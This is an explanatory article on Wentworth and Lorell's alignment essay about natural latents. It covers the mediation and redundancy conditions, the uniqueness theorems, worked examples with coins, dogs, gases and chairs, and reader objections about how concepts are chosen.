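# "Natural Latents: The Concepts" by John Wentworth and David Lorell

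## The problem of shared concepts and the mathematics of 2023

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* is an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who research the theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. It was published on 20 March 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. The essay describes a kind of variable that Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent, which summarizes what several parts of the world have in common. It contains everything that one part reveals about another and nothing else. They argue that minds that model the same world have reason to share such variables, even if the minds have little else in common. The essay explains the idea in words and examples, and the theorems behind it are in a companion post from 2023, "Natural Latents: The Math".

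### Same predictions, different insides

Suppose Alice and Bob both watch a long series of numbers from one to six. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a loaded die, while Bob trains a large neural network to predict them. After enough data, they would assign the same probabilities to any future number. Alice's model contains a quantity that explains the numbers, the bias of the die, but Bob's network may contain nothing that corresponds to it, even though their predictions agree. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a short introduction to this line of work, uses a pair like this to pose the problem.

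This is an old problem in philosophy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, connect it with W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still differ radically in their internal structure. The problem matters wherever someone has to translate between cultures, between an old scientific theory and its successor, or between a person and a machine. People care about their friends and about trees, and did so long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Friends and trees are variables in human models of the world, so an AI system needs matching variables in its own model to act on human values.

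The essay belongs to a wider programme, which Wentworth described in the AXRP podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) as a plan for understanding agency. The programme centres on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth wrote in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most physical systems affect distant things only through a short summary of their state. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people use in everyday thought, and minds of many different designs learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth called this last claim convergence and treated it as largely a matter for theorems, which the work on natural latents attempts to supply.

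Experiments on neural networks also provide evidence about convergence. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the subject of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the agreement that has held up best is local. Capable networks tend to place the same items near one another, though independently trained networks still vary a good deal in other respects. These measurements can't guarantee anything about a particular concept, but a theorem could.

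### Latents and bits

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. Statisticians usually give examples like intelligence. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues that even "ball" is a latent. People see colours and edges and feel pressures, and from these they infer both the particular ball and the general category of balls.

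In the 2023 mathematics, Alice and Bob agree on a fixed joint probability distribution over the observable parts of the world, X1 and X2. Choosing a latent L means choosing a rule that assigns probabilities to the values of L for every possible state of X1 and X2. If X1 and X2 are two batches of die rolls and L is the die's bias, the rule is the ordinary statistical one, which gives the probability of each possible bias given the rolls.

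The theorems also use a measure of information. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and the toss of a two-headed coin has none. The mutual information I(A;B) is how much learning B reduces the entropy of A on average. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the same reduction for someone who already knows C. When it is zero, A and B are independent given C, which means that learning B doesn't help someone who already knows C to guess A. For example, two rolls of a die are independent given its bias, but if the bias is unknown, a six on one roll makes a six on the other a little more likely.

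### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L is natural over X1 and X2, to within an approximation error of ε bits, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: I(X1;X2|L) ≤ ε
- Redundancy: I(L;X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(L;X2|X1) ≤ ε

Under mediation, once L is known, X1 and X2 give (almost) no further information about each other. Under redundancy, either part alone gives (almost) as much information about L as both together. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both is hard. X1 itself mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known there is nothing more to learn about it, but as a latent it contains far too much information. A constant is redundant across any parts but contains no information. Wentworth and Lorell draw the conditions as small network diagrams and measure the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.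 For these diagrams, the divergence equals the mutual information in the list.

With more than two parts, mediation means that all the parts are independent of one another given L, and redundancy has a weak and a strong form. The weak form lets an observer ignore any one part and lose almost no information about L, so that I(L;Xi|all the other parts) ≤ ε for every part Xi. The strong form requires any one part to be nearly enough without the others, so that I(L;all the other parts|Xi) ≤ ε for every Xi. With only two parts, the forms are the same, because ignoring one part leaves only the other. A thousand rolls of a die with unknown bias satisfy the weak form but not the strong one. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all thousand, while a single roll gives very little information about it.

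The general theorem of 2023 needs only the weak form, but the error it allows grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that regrouping the parts usually gives a much better bound. If the first 500 rolls are one part and the remaining 500 are the other, the theorem for two parts applies, and either half is enough for a decent estimate.

### The pipe between the parts

Let L be any latent that mediates between X1 and X2, and let R be any variable that is redundant across them. The main theorem is that L also mediates between R and the pair (X1, X2). Once L is known, R adds little information about X1 and X2, so I(R;X1,X2|L) is small.

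Wentworth and Lorell picture L as a pipe between X1 and X2. L mediates between them, meaning that information can pass from one to the other only through the pipe. The content of R is present at both ends and can only have got there through the pipe, so an observer of the pipe can learn it too.

When the errors are zero, this picture becomes a short proof. By redundancy, the probabilities of R given both X1 and X2 can be computed from either one alone, so some function of X1 always equals some function of X2. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of L, so these two functions are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So for each value of L, the probabilities of R are the same for all possible values of X1 and X2.

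For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell use their method from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. They write each assumption as a diagram, combine the diagrams by fixed rules, and add up the errors. With two parts, the error in the conclusion is at most twice the sum of the errors in the assumptions.

The short proof assumes that L adds no information about R for someone who already knows both parts, but neither condition guarantees this. An example with three independent fair coins shows how the result can fail without that assumption. Suppose X1, X2 and L are the three flips, and R records whether L and X1 landed differently (their "exclusive or"). L satisfies mediation trivially because X1 and X2 are independent anyway. R satisfies redundancy because, without L, it gives no information about X1 or X2. Yet anyone who knows L can work out X1 from R, so R gives them one bit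 of information about the world beyond what L provides.

The theorem therefore also assumes that L and R are independent given X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell ensure this by resampling L. They keep the probabilities of L for each state of the parts, discard L's actual value, and draw a new one from those probabilities, independently of everything else. The new L has the same statistical relation to X1 and X2, so it meets whichever conditions the old one met, and it has no link to R except through X1 and X2. In the example, L becomes a fresh coin flip, and R no longer reveals X1.

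Resampling also supplies a joint distribution in which to compare the two agents' latents. Alice's model relates her latent to the parts, and Bob's model does the same for his, but neither model contains both latents.

The randomness of the new draw matters. Suppose the parts are single die rolls, and the bias is replaced with the exact frequency of each face in the whole series. Anyone who has these frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by counting. The frequencies fail both conditions. A bias drawn at random from the values that the rolls make plausible avoids this problem, because the draw blurs the last digits, which cause the failures. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

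### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent L is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so it can play either role in the theorem. When L takes the role of R, the theorem shows that any other mediator M contains all the information about the parts that L does, and perhaps more. L is therefore the smallest variable that mediates, a property called minimality. When L is the mediator instead, it contains all the information about the parts that any other redundant variable does. This makes L the largest redundant variable, which is called maximality.

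If L and M are both natural, each leaves the other nothing to add, and the probabilities of X1 and X2 are the same given L, given M, or given both. The authors turn this into a uniqueness result by relabelling. They replace each value of a latent with the distribution over X1 and X2 that it implies, which they call the latent's standard form. In standard form, L and M are the same variable, or approximately the same where the conditions hold approximately. The relabelling strips out irrelevant noise. One natural latent for a run of coin flips might be the coin's bias, and another might be the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some day in 2033. Both have the same standard form. (Wentworth and Lorell later introduced a stricter, deterministic kind of natural latent that leaves no room for such noise.)

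Alice can infer something about Bob's network from this. If the bias of the die is natural across two batches of numbers, then any activations in the network that mediate between the batches must encode the bias, possibly along with much else. Any activations that Bob could estimate well from either batch alone contain no information about the numbers beyond what the bias provides. Activations with both properties match the bias. The argument requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the numbers. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe this requirement as a potential weakness.

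### Two batches of a thousand flips

Nontrivial exact natural latents are rare. They require some feature of X1 that always equals some feature of X2, and X1 and X2 must be independent given that feature. Interesting cases are nearly always approximate, so how useful the theorem is depends on how large the errors are. Wentworth and Lorell work through one case.

A coin has an unknown bias, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Alice flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Bob does the same with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. Unless the bias is very close to one half, they will almost certainly find the same median. Let X1 be Alice's flips, X2 Bob's flips, L the bias and R Alice's median.

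Mediation holds exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. The side assumption and one half of redundancy also hold exactly, because Alice's flips fix the median. The only error is in the other half of redundancy, and it equals how uncertain someone who has seen only Bob's flips would be about Alice's median.

Only the numbers of heads matter, N1 for Alice and N2 for Bob. Under the uniform prior, every value of N2 from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and the probability of N1 given N2 is

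P(N1|N2) = C(1000, N1) · B(N1+N2+1, 2001−N1−N2) / B(N2+1, 1001−N2)

where C(1000, N1) is the number of ways to place N1 heads among 1,000 flips, and B is the beta function, B(a,b) = (a−1)!(b−1)!/(a+b−1)!. Summing over the values of N1 above and below 500 gives the chance of each median for a given N2. The average entropy over all values of N2, which the authors computed with a short script, is 0.058 bits.

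They also checked the figure by hand. The median is uncertain only when the bias is near one half, where it carries about one bit. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so the range of uncertainty around one half is about 0.06 wide. Under a uniform prior, the bias falls in that range about 6 per cent of the time, which gives about 0.06 bits.

Doubling the total error gives the theorem's guarantee that the coin's bias determines Alice's median to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that more careful bookkeeping lowers this bound to 0.058. The true figure is close to 0.04 bits, because someone who knows the bias faces only the chance variation in Alice's flips, without the added uncertainty of estimating the bias from Bob's. This narrows the range in which the median is in doubt by a factor of √2.

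The redundancy error would be much larger, though, if R were the bias itself instead of the median. A second batch of the same size sharpens an estimate of the bias by a factof √2, which amounts to half a bit, and for large batches that half bit does not shrink as the batches grow. One batch of 1,000 flips provides a little over four bits about the bias in total. The bias is still a natural latent over the two batches, but much more loosely than the 0.058 bits for the median might suggest.

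## The test and the examples in the March 2024 post

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the March 2024 post mainly for people who want to use natural latents to clarify their own thinking and communication, and less for researchers who might extend the mathematics. In place of proofs, it offers a quick check that anyone can apply to a variable and some parts of the world:

- Are the parts approximately independent of each other, given the variable?
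- Can someone estimate the variable to reasonable precision from any one part, or from any typical subset of the parts?

These questions are informal versions of mediation and of the strong form of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell warn that nearly every example in the post skips over some subtlety. As an exercise, they invite readers to find a detail that would disqualify a supposed natural latent, then look for a variable that accounts for that detail.

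### The green lines

In the opening example, Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it and sends it to Bob. Bob adds random purple lines of his own, and they hang the two pictures side by side. Carol watches all this and wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's without memorising more than she has to. It makes sense for her to remember the green lines.

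The green lines pass both parts of the check. Bob drew his purple lines at random, so once Carol knows the green lines, Alice's purple lines can't help her predict his picture. This means the pictures are independent given the green lines, which is mediation. Both pictures also contain all the green lines, so anyone who sees either picture can copy them out, which is redundancy.

Other candidates fail the test. Alice's whole picture mediates, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct her purple lines from Bob's picture. The green lines on the left half of the sheet are redundant, because they are visible in both pictures. But they don't mediate, because the right half of Alice's picture would still help Carol predict the right half of Bob's.

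In the comments, one reader asked about a spot that both Alice and Bob paint purple. The spot is part of the natural latent if their plan called for purple there, but not if they both chose purple by chance, because then Alice's paint gives no information about Bob's. Another reader asked whether Carol must also remember the rules of the project, such as the rule that Bob adds only purple lines. Nobody could work out the rules from a single picture, so they can't be part of the latent. The green lines are a natural latent for someone who already knows the rules, as Carol does.

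The parts can be properties of a single object. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes a collection of red tulips under a metre tall and yellow sunflowers over a metre and a half. The parts are a plant's height and flower colour, and the latent is its species. Within each species, height and colour are unrelated, and either one is enough to identify the species. If taller tulips tended to be a darker red, mediation would hold only approximately, because height would still help someone who knew the species guess the colour. A few dwarf sunflowers the size of tulips would instead weaken redundancy.

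### Dogs by the thousand

People think of dogs as a kind of thing and separate what they know about dogs in general from the details of any particular dog. Before applying the test to these general properties, one has to decide what the parts are.

Individual dogs, the obvious choice, fail on redundancy. Dogs usually have four legs, but someone who had met only a three-legged dog would get a wrong idea of dogs in general. Even seeing one four-legged dog isn't enough to tell how common four legs are.

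Wentworth and Lorell therefore take large sets of dogs as the parts. They put 1,000 or 10,000 randomly chosen dogs in one set and the same number of other dogs in another. Suppose, for illustration, that one dog in a hundred has three legs. A random set of 10,000 would contain about 100 such dogs, give or take ten, so either set would give a rate close to 1 per cent. The same goes for size, coat and temperament, provided that the sets are large and varied enough, since a set of only greyhounds would give a poor idea of how much dogs weigh.

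Mediation also holds only approximately. Puppies from the same litter resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs don't explain. If one puppy is in the first set and its sister is in the second, the first set provides a little extra information about the second. But most dogs are not close relatives, so it is easy to choose sets with few such pairs. Wentworth and Lorell expect many choices of sets to give approximately the same latent.

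Wentworth and Lorell admit that using random sets is inelegant. The parts could be individual dogs under the weak form of redundancy, but they prefer the strong form in the post because it makes the arguments easier to follow and gives tighter error bounds.

One reader of the post pointed out that the average of even a large sample can fail the check when extreme cases dominate, as they do with wealth, earthquakes and pandemics. A single billionaire can multiply the average wealth of a sample, so two samples of realistic size may have very different averages. The reader suggested the tail index as a better candidate. This number describes how quickly cases become rarer as they become more extreme, and people can estimate it from the overall pattern of the data.

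### Three flips and a thousand

Suppose the parts are three flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip isn't enough to determine it, so it fails the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also rule out any other variable as a natural latent. By redundancy, the first flip alone must be enough to work out the latent. A flip has only two outcomes, so the latent must either match the first flip or be a constant.

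Both possibilities fail. Under the uniform prior, the chance of a head after h heads in n flips is (h+1)/(n+2). A single head therefore raises the chance that the next flip is a head from 1/2 to 2/3, so the flips are not independent given a constant. Now suppose the latent matches the first flip, which was a head. The chance of a head on the third flip is then 3/4 if the second was a head and 1/2 if it was a tail. The second flip still gives information about the third, so mediation fails. Redundancy also fails, because the later flips don't determine the first. Even if both are heads, the first was a tail with probability 1/4.

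With 1,000 flips, the parts can be the first 500 and the second 500. Suppose the first half contains 300 heads. From that half alone, an observer would estimate the bias at 0.6, give or take about 0.02. The second half would very probably lead to a similar estimate, so redundancy holds to reasonable precision. Mediation holds exactly, because if the bias is 0.6, the second half will contain about 300 heads, give or take 11, whatever happened in the first. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two halves.

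A reader asked how three flips could differ fundamentally from a thousand when the mathematics looked the same. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the only difference was the size of the error, since a natural latent over three flips exists only to a much worse approximation than over a thousand.

Whether an error is large depends on how much information the flips provide about the bias in total. One flip provides about 0.28 bits, less than half of the 0.63 bits that three provide. Either half of a thousand flips provides about 3.9 bits, nearly nine-tenths of the 4.4 bits from the full thousand. The shortfall is larger in bits for the thousand flips, at 0.5 against 0.35, but much smaller relative to the total.

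An exact count of heads does much worse than an approximate bias, for the same reason that the exact frequencies of the die rolls failed. If 620 of the 1,000 flips are heads, someone who knows this count and sees 300 heads in the first half can deduce that the second half contains exactly 320. Mediation fails because the halves are not independent given the count. On average, they share about 3.4 bits of information when the count is unknown and about 4.6 bits when it is known. Redundancy also fails, because an observer of one half can't tell how many heads came up in the other.

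*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a later post, leaves out the troublesome last digits by specifying the bias only "to reasonable precision" in both conditions. Rounding helps only up to a point. If we keep only whether the coin favours heads or tails, one half of the flips is usually enough to work that out, but the two halves are far from independent given that fact alone.

### Magnets and phase changes

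The physical examples show how the choice of parts affects the result. The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, is a large square grid of tiny magnets, each pointing either up or down. The more of a magnet's neighbours point up, the more likely it is to point up too.

When this influence is weak, distant regions of the grid are approximately independent, so the natural latent over them is empty. When the influence is strong enough, most of the magnets, even distant ones, settle into the same direction. This consensus direction is then a natural latent over distant chunks of the grid, because a single large chunk is enough to determine it and the chunks are approximately independent given the direction.

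The chunks must be large because a single magnet may point against the majority, much as a single dog may have three legs. They must also be far apart because neighbouring magnets affect each other directly, which the consensus direction doesn't account for. No natural latent exists over the individual magnets, but many different choices of distant chunks give the same natural latent.

Physicists call the switch between the weak and strong cases a phase change. A different variable becomes the natural latent, so an observer has to calculate something else from each chunk. If the consensus only flips from up to down, the natural latent is the same variable with a new value. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change by the change of variable, and they think the definition carries over to other fields.

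### Gas in a box and in a piston

A gas in a sealed, insulated box has an enormous number of particles. Collisions soon scramble their positions and momenta, but the total energy stays the same. The parts here are the complete states of the gas at two well-separated times. An observer can calculate the energy from either state, and once the energy is known, the earlier state adds practically nothing to a prediction of the later one. The energy is therefore a natural latent over the two states.

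In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell generalise this example to Markov chains, which are systems whose next state depends only on the present one, usually with some randomness. If one component of the state almost certainly survives over a long enough period while the process scrambles everything else, that component is an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last.

The energy of the gas is also a natural latent over space. Near equilibrium, the temperature is almost the same throughout the box, so any chunk with enough particles gives a precise estimate of the energy. Chunks that are far enough apart are approximately independent given that energy. This independence holds for an observer with ordinary limits. If the particles follow deterministic laws, someone who could track every particle might find faint traces of the gas's history that link distant chunks.

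In the sealed box, the volume and the amount of gas don't change, so energy is the only unknown the chunks share. A gas in a piston can expand, exchange heat with its surroundings, and gain or lose particles. One chunk then gives information about the temperature, pressure and density of all the others. These three quantities together are a natural latent over well-separated chunks.

Any two of temperature, pressure and density are enough, because the ideal gas law, P = (n/V)RT, fixes the third. Here P is the pressure, n/V is the density in moles per unit of volume, R is a constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals, for example, the density must be about 40 moles per cubic metre. Temperature and pressure are therefore the same latent as temperature and density, written differently. Either pair applies only to chunks at the same moment, since all three quantities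 can change over time.

Wentworth and Lorell then consider two pistons of the same radius pushing against each other. Near equilibrium, the pressures are equal, but the temperatures and densities may differ. At 100 kilopascals, one piston might contain gas at 300 kelvin and 40 moles per cubic metre, and the other gas at 400 kelvin and 30 moles per cubic metre. Someone who examines the first piston learns the pressure in the second but not its temperature. Pressure alone is therefore the natural latent across the two pistons, while chunks of gas within either piston still share both pressure and temperature. If the pistons are in thermal contact instead of pushing against each other, heat flows until their temperatures match, and temperature becomes the natural latent across them.

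### A chair in space and time

If the gas in a piston cools until it becomes a rigid solid, its natural latents change again. The pieces now keep their arrangement, so the position and orientation of one piece reveal where the others are. This is another phase change in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. They write that temperature and pressure are presumably no longer a natural latent. The pieces still share a temperature when the solid is in equilibrium, but temperature and pressure fail the check because they leave out position and orientation, which the pieces now also share.

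The post's example of a rigid body is a wooden chair, which has two natural latents. The chair's position and orientation are a natural latent over its parts at a given moment. Someone who knows the chair's shape and sees the position and angle of one leg can work out roughly where the seat and the back are. Given the position and orientation of the whole chair, the small vibrations of its parts are roughly independent.

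The other natural latent is the chair's geometry, meaning the shapes of its parts and how they fit together. Here the parts of the world are the states of the chair at different times, and an observer can measure the geometry at any of those times. People may move the chair a lot between them, so in a simple model, knowing where it stood last month doesn't help predict where it stands now. The positions of its components at the two times are therefore independent given the geometry.

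This account leaves out sound and heat, which travel through the wood and link the motions of nearby pieces. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating them as background information, so that position and orientation are a natural latent given the chair's acoustics and temperature. The choice of background therefore affects which latents are natural. In their view, the chair is a single object because it has these two natural latents, and treating it as one becomes less useful as the assumptions behind them break down. For example, if a leg comes off, you can no longer tell where the seat is from the leg's position.

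## Why different minds might share these variables: the post's arguments and the replies to them

The 2023 theorems imply that Alice's and Bob's latents match if both use natural latents, but they don't explain why any mind would use them. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons in the March 2024 post, one about memory and one about language.

### Limited memory

Carol doesn't know which details of Bob's picture she will have to predict, so she wants to remember everything that might help. Her memory is limited, so she wants the smallest summary that keeps all of that information, which by minimality is the green lines.

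For a rigorous version, Wentworth and Lorell point to the Gooder Regulator Theorem, from Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator is any system that uses data to control something. In the theorem, it must compress its data before it receives one of many possible goals. If those goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows decisions as good as the full data would is equivalent to the probability of each state of the world given the data, so the regulator must contain a model of the world.

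The argument depends on Carol not knowing what she will need. If she knew that people would ask her only about the top left corner, she could forget most of the green lines. One reader of the post pointed out that some lines matter more than others, so someone short of time might remember a rough message instead of every line.

The memory argument fails for dogs, as Wentworth and Lorell admit. The general properties of dogs include their shared genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes of data. Nobody remembers all that or can work it out by looking at dogs. Yet people think of individual dogs as roughly independent given some general properties, most of which they don't know. They use the variable to organise their knowledge even though they haven't stored its value. Wentworth and Lorell have some intuitions about why this is useful, but they call it an open research question. The memory argument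 therefore works best for short summaries, such as the energy of a gas, and leaves many everyday categories unexplained.

### Learning "dog" from five examples

The second argument starts from how quickly people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A rule for recognising dogs classifies each image as a dog or not, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled example rules out at best half of the remaining rules, so finding an arbitrary rule would take about 2^8,000,000 examples. Allowing for ambiguous images changes the number but not the conclusion.

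People usually grasp what someone means by "dog" after one to five examples. Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 rules, so a learner must begin with a very short list of candidate rules. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people narrow down the possibilities almost entirely without labels, by looking at the world and noticing patterns that other people also notice.

People mostly agree about dogs even though they have seen different ones. A good candidate for a word's meaning is therefore something people can estimate from any typical sample, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that words refer to the most informative such variables. Where a natural latent exists, it is the most informative variable that meets the redundancy condition (maximality), so words would refer to natural latents.

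The step to redundancy is well supported, since language could hardly work otherwise. But the post offers no separate argument that words refer to the *most* informative redundant variables. For example, people could agree on a word for coins that favour heads, even though the exact bias contains more information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge "a lot of sketchiness" in the argument.

A reader replied that people learn new concepts largely by drawing on ones they already have. Someone learning "dog" already knows about animals, heads, eyes and legs, and only needs to notice a few differences from other mammals, such as size and ear shape. In the exchange that followed, one estimate reduced the figure of 2^8,000,000 to 2^1,000,000. The reader thought it was closer to 2^8, and doubted that anyone could name 500 attributes that matter for learning a new species of mammal.

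Even by the reader's figure, learning an arbitrary way to sort animals would take 256 examples, one for each kind that eight yes-or-no attributes can distinguish. Someone who needs only five must still favour some groupings over others. The reply also leaves unexplained how people came to share the earlier concepts, such as "animal" and "leg". But it does suggest that concepts build on one another, which the post's argument leaves out.

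### Dogs defined by dogs

The argument about words seems circular. It defines "dog" by what people can learn from typical samples of dogs, but nobody can collect those samples without knowing which animals are dogs.

Wentworth and Lorell answer with clustering, a family of methods for sorting data into groups. They treat each animal as a point in a space whose axes are properties like size and fur length. Dogs form a cluster of points in this space, and the general properties of dogs are the statistics of the cluster. A standard algorithm starts from a guess and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

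- Assign each point to a cluster, given the current estimates of the clusters' parameters.
- Estimate the parameters again, given the new assignments.

Suppose six animals weigh 3, 4, 5, 20, 30 and 40 kilograms, and we want two clusters, each described by its average weight. If we guess averages of 3 and 4, the lightest animal forms one cluster and the remaining five form the second, which has an average of 19.8. The 4- and 5-kilogram animals are now closer to the light cluster's average, so they move there, and the averages become 4 and 30. After that, no animal moves. If we start from 30 and 40 instead, the 20-kilogram animal ends up in the light cluster, and the averages are 8 and 35. These are the only two stable ways to split the animals.

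Wentworth and Lorell expect different minds to choose their concepts from a fairly small set that the environment provides. They expect most of these choices to match, though not all.

Whether an animal is a dog is a natural latent over its properties, because you can tell from just its face, fur, bark or genome. The parameters of the dog cluster are also a natural latent, over large sets of dogs.

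A reader objected that this only moves the problem from the choice of animals to the choice of properties. An animal has nearly endless properties we could measure, and we look at fur and barking because we already know what dogs are like. All the relevant properties may lead to the same clusters, but this doesn't explain how a mind without the concept of a dog would know which properties are relevant.

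Wentworth replied that circular definitions are a problem only when they repeat each other. He expanded on this in a follow-up post, *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*. If a landlord defines a big dog as one that isn't small and a small dog as one that isn't big, we can't tell which dogs are big. Similarly, the equations x = y − 1 and y = x + 1 contain the same information and leave x free to be any number. But x = y − 1 and y = x/2 have exactly one solution, x = −2 and y = −1, even though each defines one unknown by the other. The two steps of a clustering algorithm are like the second pair. They may allow several solutions, but usually not a continuous range.

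This deals with the circularity but not with the choice of properties. Wentworth agreed that the choice was a separate issue and said he expected the robustness of clusters to resolve it. The idea in the post is to look for clusters that stay the same across a typical, wide variety of properties. That still requires a way to decide which properties are typical, which is close to what the reader was asking for.

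The reader wanted a theory that starts from the physical world and arrives at concepts, as thermodynamics does for the gas in a sealed box. Wentworth points out in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, his yearly research update, that the same few quantities, such as the energy, are all that help predict the gas, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The March 2024 post has no comparable derivation for dogs.

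### Laws

Laws seem to be a counterexample to the idea that the environment determines which concepts are natural, because people invent laws and can change them. Wentworth and Lorell reply with an example about vehicles. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters. Manufacturers could change the clusters by building enough vehicles of other shapes, but nobody can change them just by deciding to group the existing vehicles differently.

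The same goes for laws. Many people agree on what the laws are, and police officers and courts enforce them fairly consistently. An observer could therefore learn the laws from any typical group of these people, which makes the laws redundant. By maximality, any natural latent over such groups must include them. Aliens who watched these people and built their models around natural latents would therefore model the laws too. They could try to persuade people to adopt different laws, but they couldn't change the laws by reinterpreting the same behaviour.

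This argument uses only half of the definition. Wentworth and Lorell set mediation aside because, for concepts as abstract as laws, it usually holds only given many lower-level facts. They also assume that a natural latent over the people exists. Even if one does, it would contain everything else the groups have in common, such as their language and money, so the aliens would have the information about the laws but might not have a separate concept of law.

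### Too many latents

Another reader noted that the green lines pass the test even though they are arbitrary, which suggests that a natural latent need not be a natural concept. A second commenter answered that the arbitrary choice was the pair of pictures, not the latent. Alice's green lines are useless for understanding anything beyond the two pictures. They would be worth remembering if many artists copied them, other sets of lines inspired rival movements, and business owners and programmers preferred different movements, because the lines on someone's wall would then be evidence about the owner.

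According to this reply, the test identifies what is natural over given parts of the world, but something else must determine which parts are worth considering. Wentworth and Lorell see natural latents as a foundation for richer structures that are closer to everyday concepts.

Robert Adragna asked which of the many natural latents in a dataset an advanced AI system would learn. Any group of dogs has its own shared properties. For example, three-legged grey dogs share everything that dogs in general do, plus three legs and grey fur. Twenty dogs can form more than a million groups, so no system could learn a separate latent for every group in a large dataset. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) mentions a related worry from Charlie Steiner, that there would be too many concepts for human values.

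A mind that already has the concepts "dog", "three-legged" and "grey" can combine them, so it doesn't have to store every combination. But this doesn't explain why it would learn those three concepts first. Wentworth and Lorell answered a similar complaint elsewhere by saying that some latents are natural over much larger regions of space and time than others. That could be a reason to learn "dog" before "three-legged grey dog", but it doesn't yet give a rule for choosing which concepts to learn.

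Trees raise a different problem, because two firs share needles and cones that an acacia lacks. A latent over individual trees can't account for the resemblance between the firs if it leaves out these details, but it can't be worked out from the acacia if it includes them. The commenter who defended the green lines concluded that a mixed collection of trees has no natural latent. "Tree" would instead be a natural latent over the concepts "fir", "acacia", "elm" and so on, each of which would be a natural latent over individual trees.

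Large random sets can avoid this problem, as they did for dogs. Two large samples from the same mixed forest would give similar estimates of how common each species is and what its trees look like. But these statistics contain all the details of firs and acacias, so we still need a hierarchy to isolate what trees in general have in common.

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), Thane Ruthenis sketches a procedure that takes every possible group of variables and finds the information all its members share. It then removes any of that information that is also shared by all members of a larger group containing them, and deletes any group with nothing left. With three firs and three acacias, the group of all six would keep what trees have in common, and the group of firs would keep only what is special to firs. Checking every group is practical for six trees, which form 63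 groups, but thirty trees form more than a billion.

### One atom of a dog

Redundancy is also hard to apply to information that several parts contain only jointly. A carbon atom in a dog could just as well be in a cat or an elephant, so nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom, and the strong form of redundancy fails. The weak form is too lenient because it requires only that people can recognise the dog with one atom missing, and they could do so with far more missing.

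Larger chunks may solve the problem for dogs, especially if they contain DNA, but they don't always help. The reader who raised this objection imagined a tiny machine in which every atom has a precise place. The position of one arm might fit either gathering materials or travelling fast, so even a piece that large wouldn't show what the machine was doing. The parts could instead be moments in time, since a dog is still a dog from one moment to the next. The reader found this unsatisfying because many concepts seem to describe how parts fit together at a single moment.

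The authors replied that they were actively working on this. They wanted a condition between the two forms of redundancy. Suppose most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog. The authors hoped to show that the atoms' probabilities, given that they make up a dog, must then have some simple structure, with an error that shrinks as the necessary percentage gets smaller.

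This fails as stated, because information can be present in a combination of parts without being present in any one of them. The "exclusive or" in the earlier example of three coins is like this, since seeing one fair coin doesn't reveal whether two of them landed differently. More elaborate schemes spread information over many parts so that any 2 per cent of them reveal it, while a single part reveals nothing. The parts then depend on one another in complicated ways, even for someone who knows the hidden information.

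The authors pointed out that their version of this trick needs parts with an exponentially large amount of entropy, so the result might hold if the size of the parts is limited. But a size limit may not be enough, because Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, can spread a secret over a billion parts in this way with only about 30 bits in each.

*You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets* instead looks for information that is redundant across groups of parts. Small and large groups would give different levels of description. Removing the information already present at lower levels would leave roughly the information available only from the parts in combination.

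### Chairs, honesty and goodness

Wentworth and Lorell often use gases, dogs and coins as examples, and rarely discuss concepts like friendship or beauty. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes this narrow range and how loosely they connect the mathematics to their examples. It proposes a broader set of test cases, including balls and dogs in general, a particular ball, a particular dog, monogamy, and consciousness.

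One reader suggested adding chairs. An office chair, a stool and an aeroplane seat look very different, but they are all things one person can sit on. The March 2024 post explains why a particular wooden chair is a single object, but not why people put all these things in one category. A commenter on that post had similarly argued that a theory of concepts should start from what information lets people do, not only from what it helps them predict.

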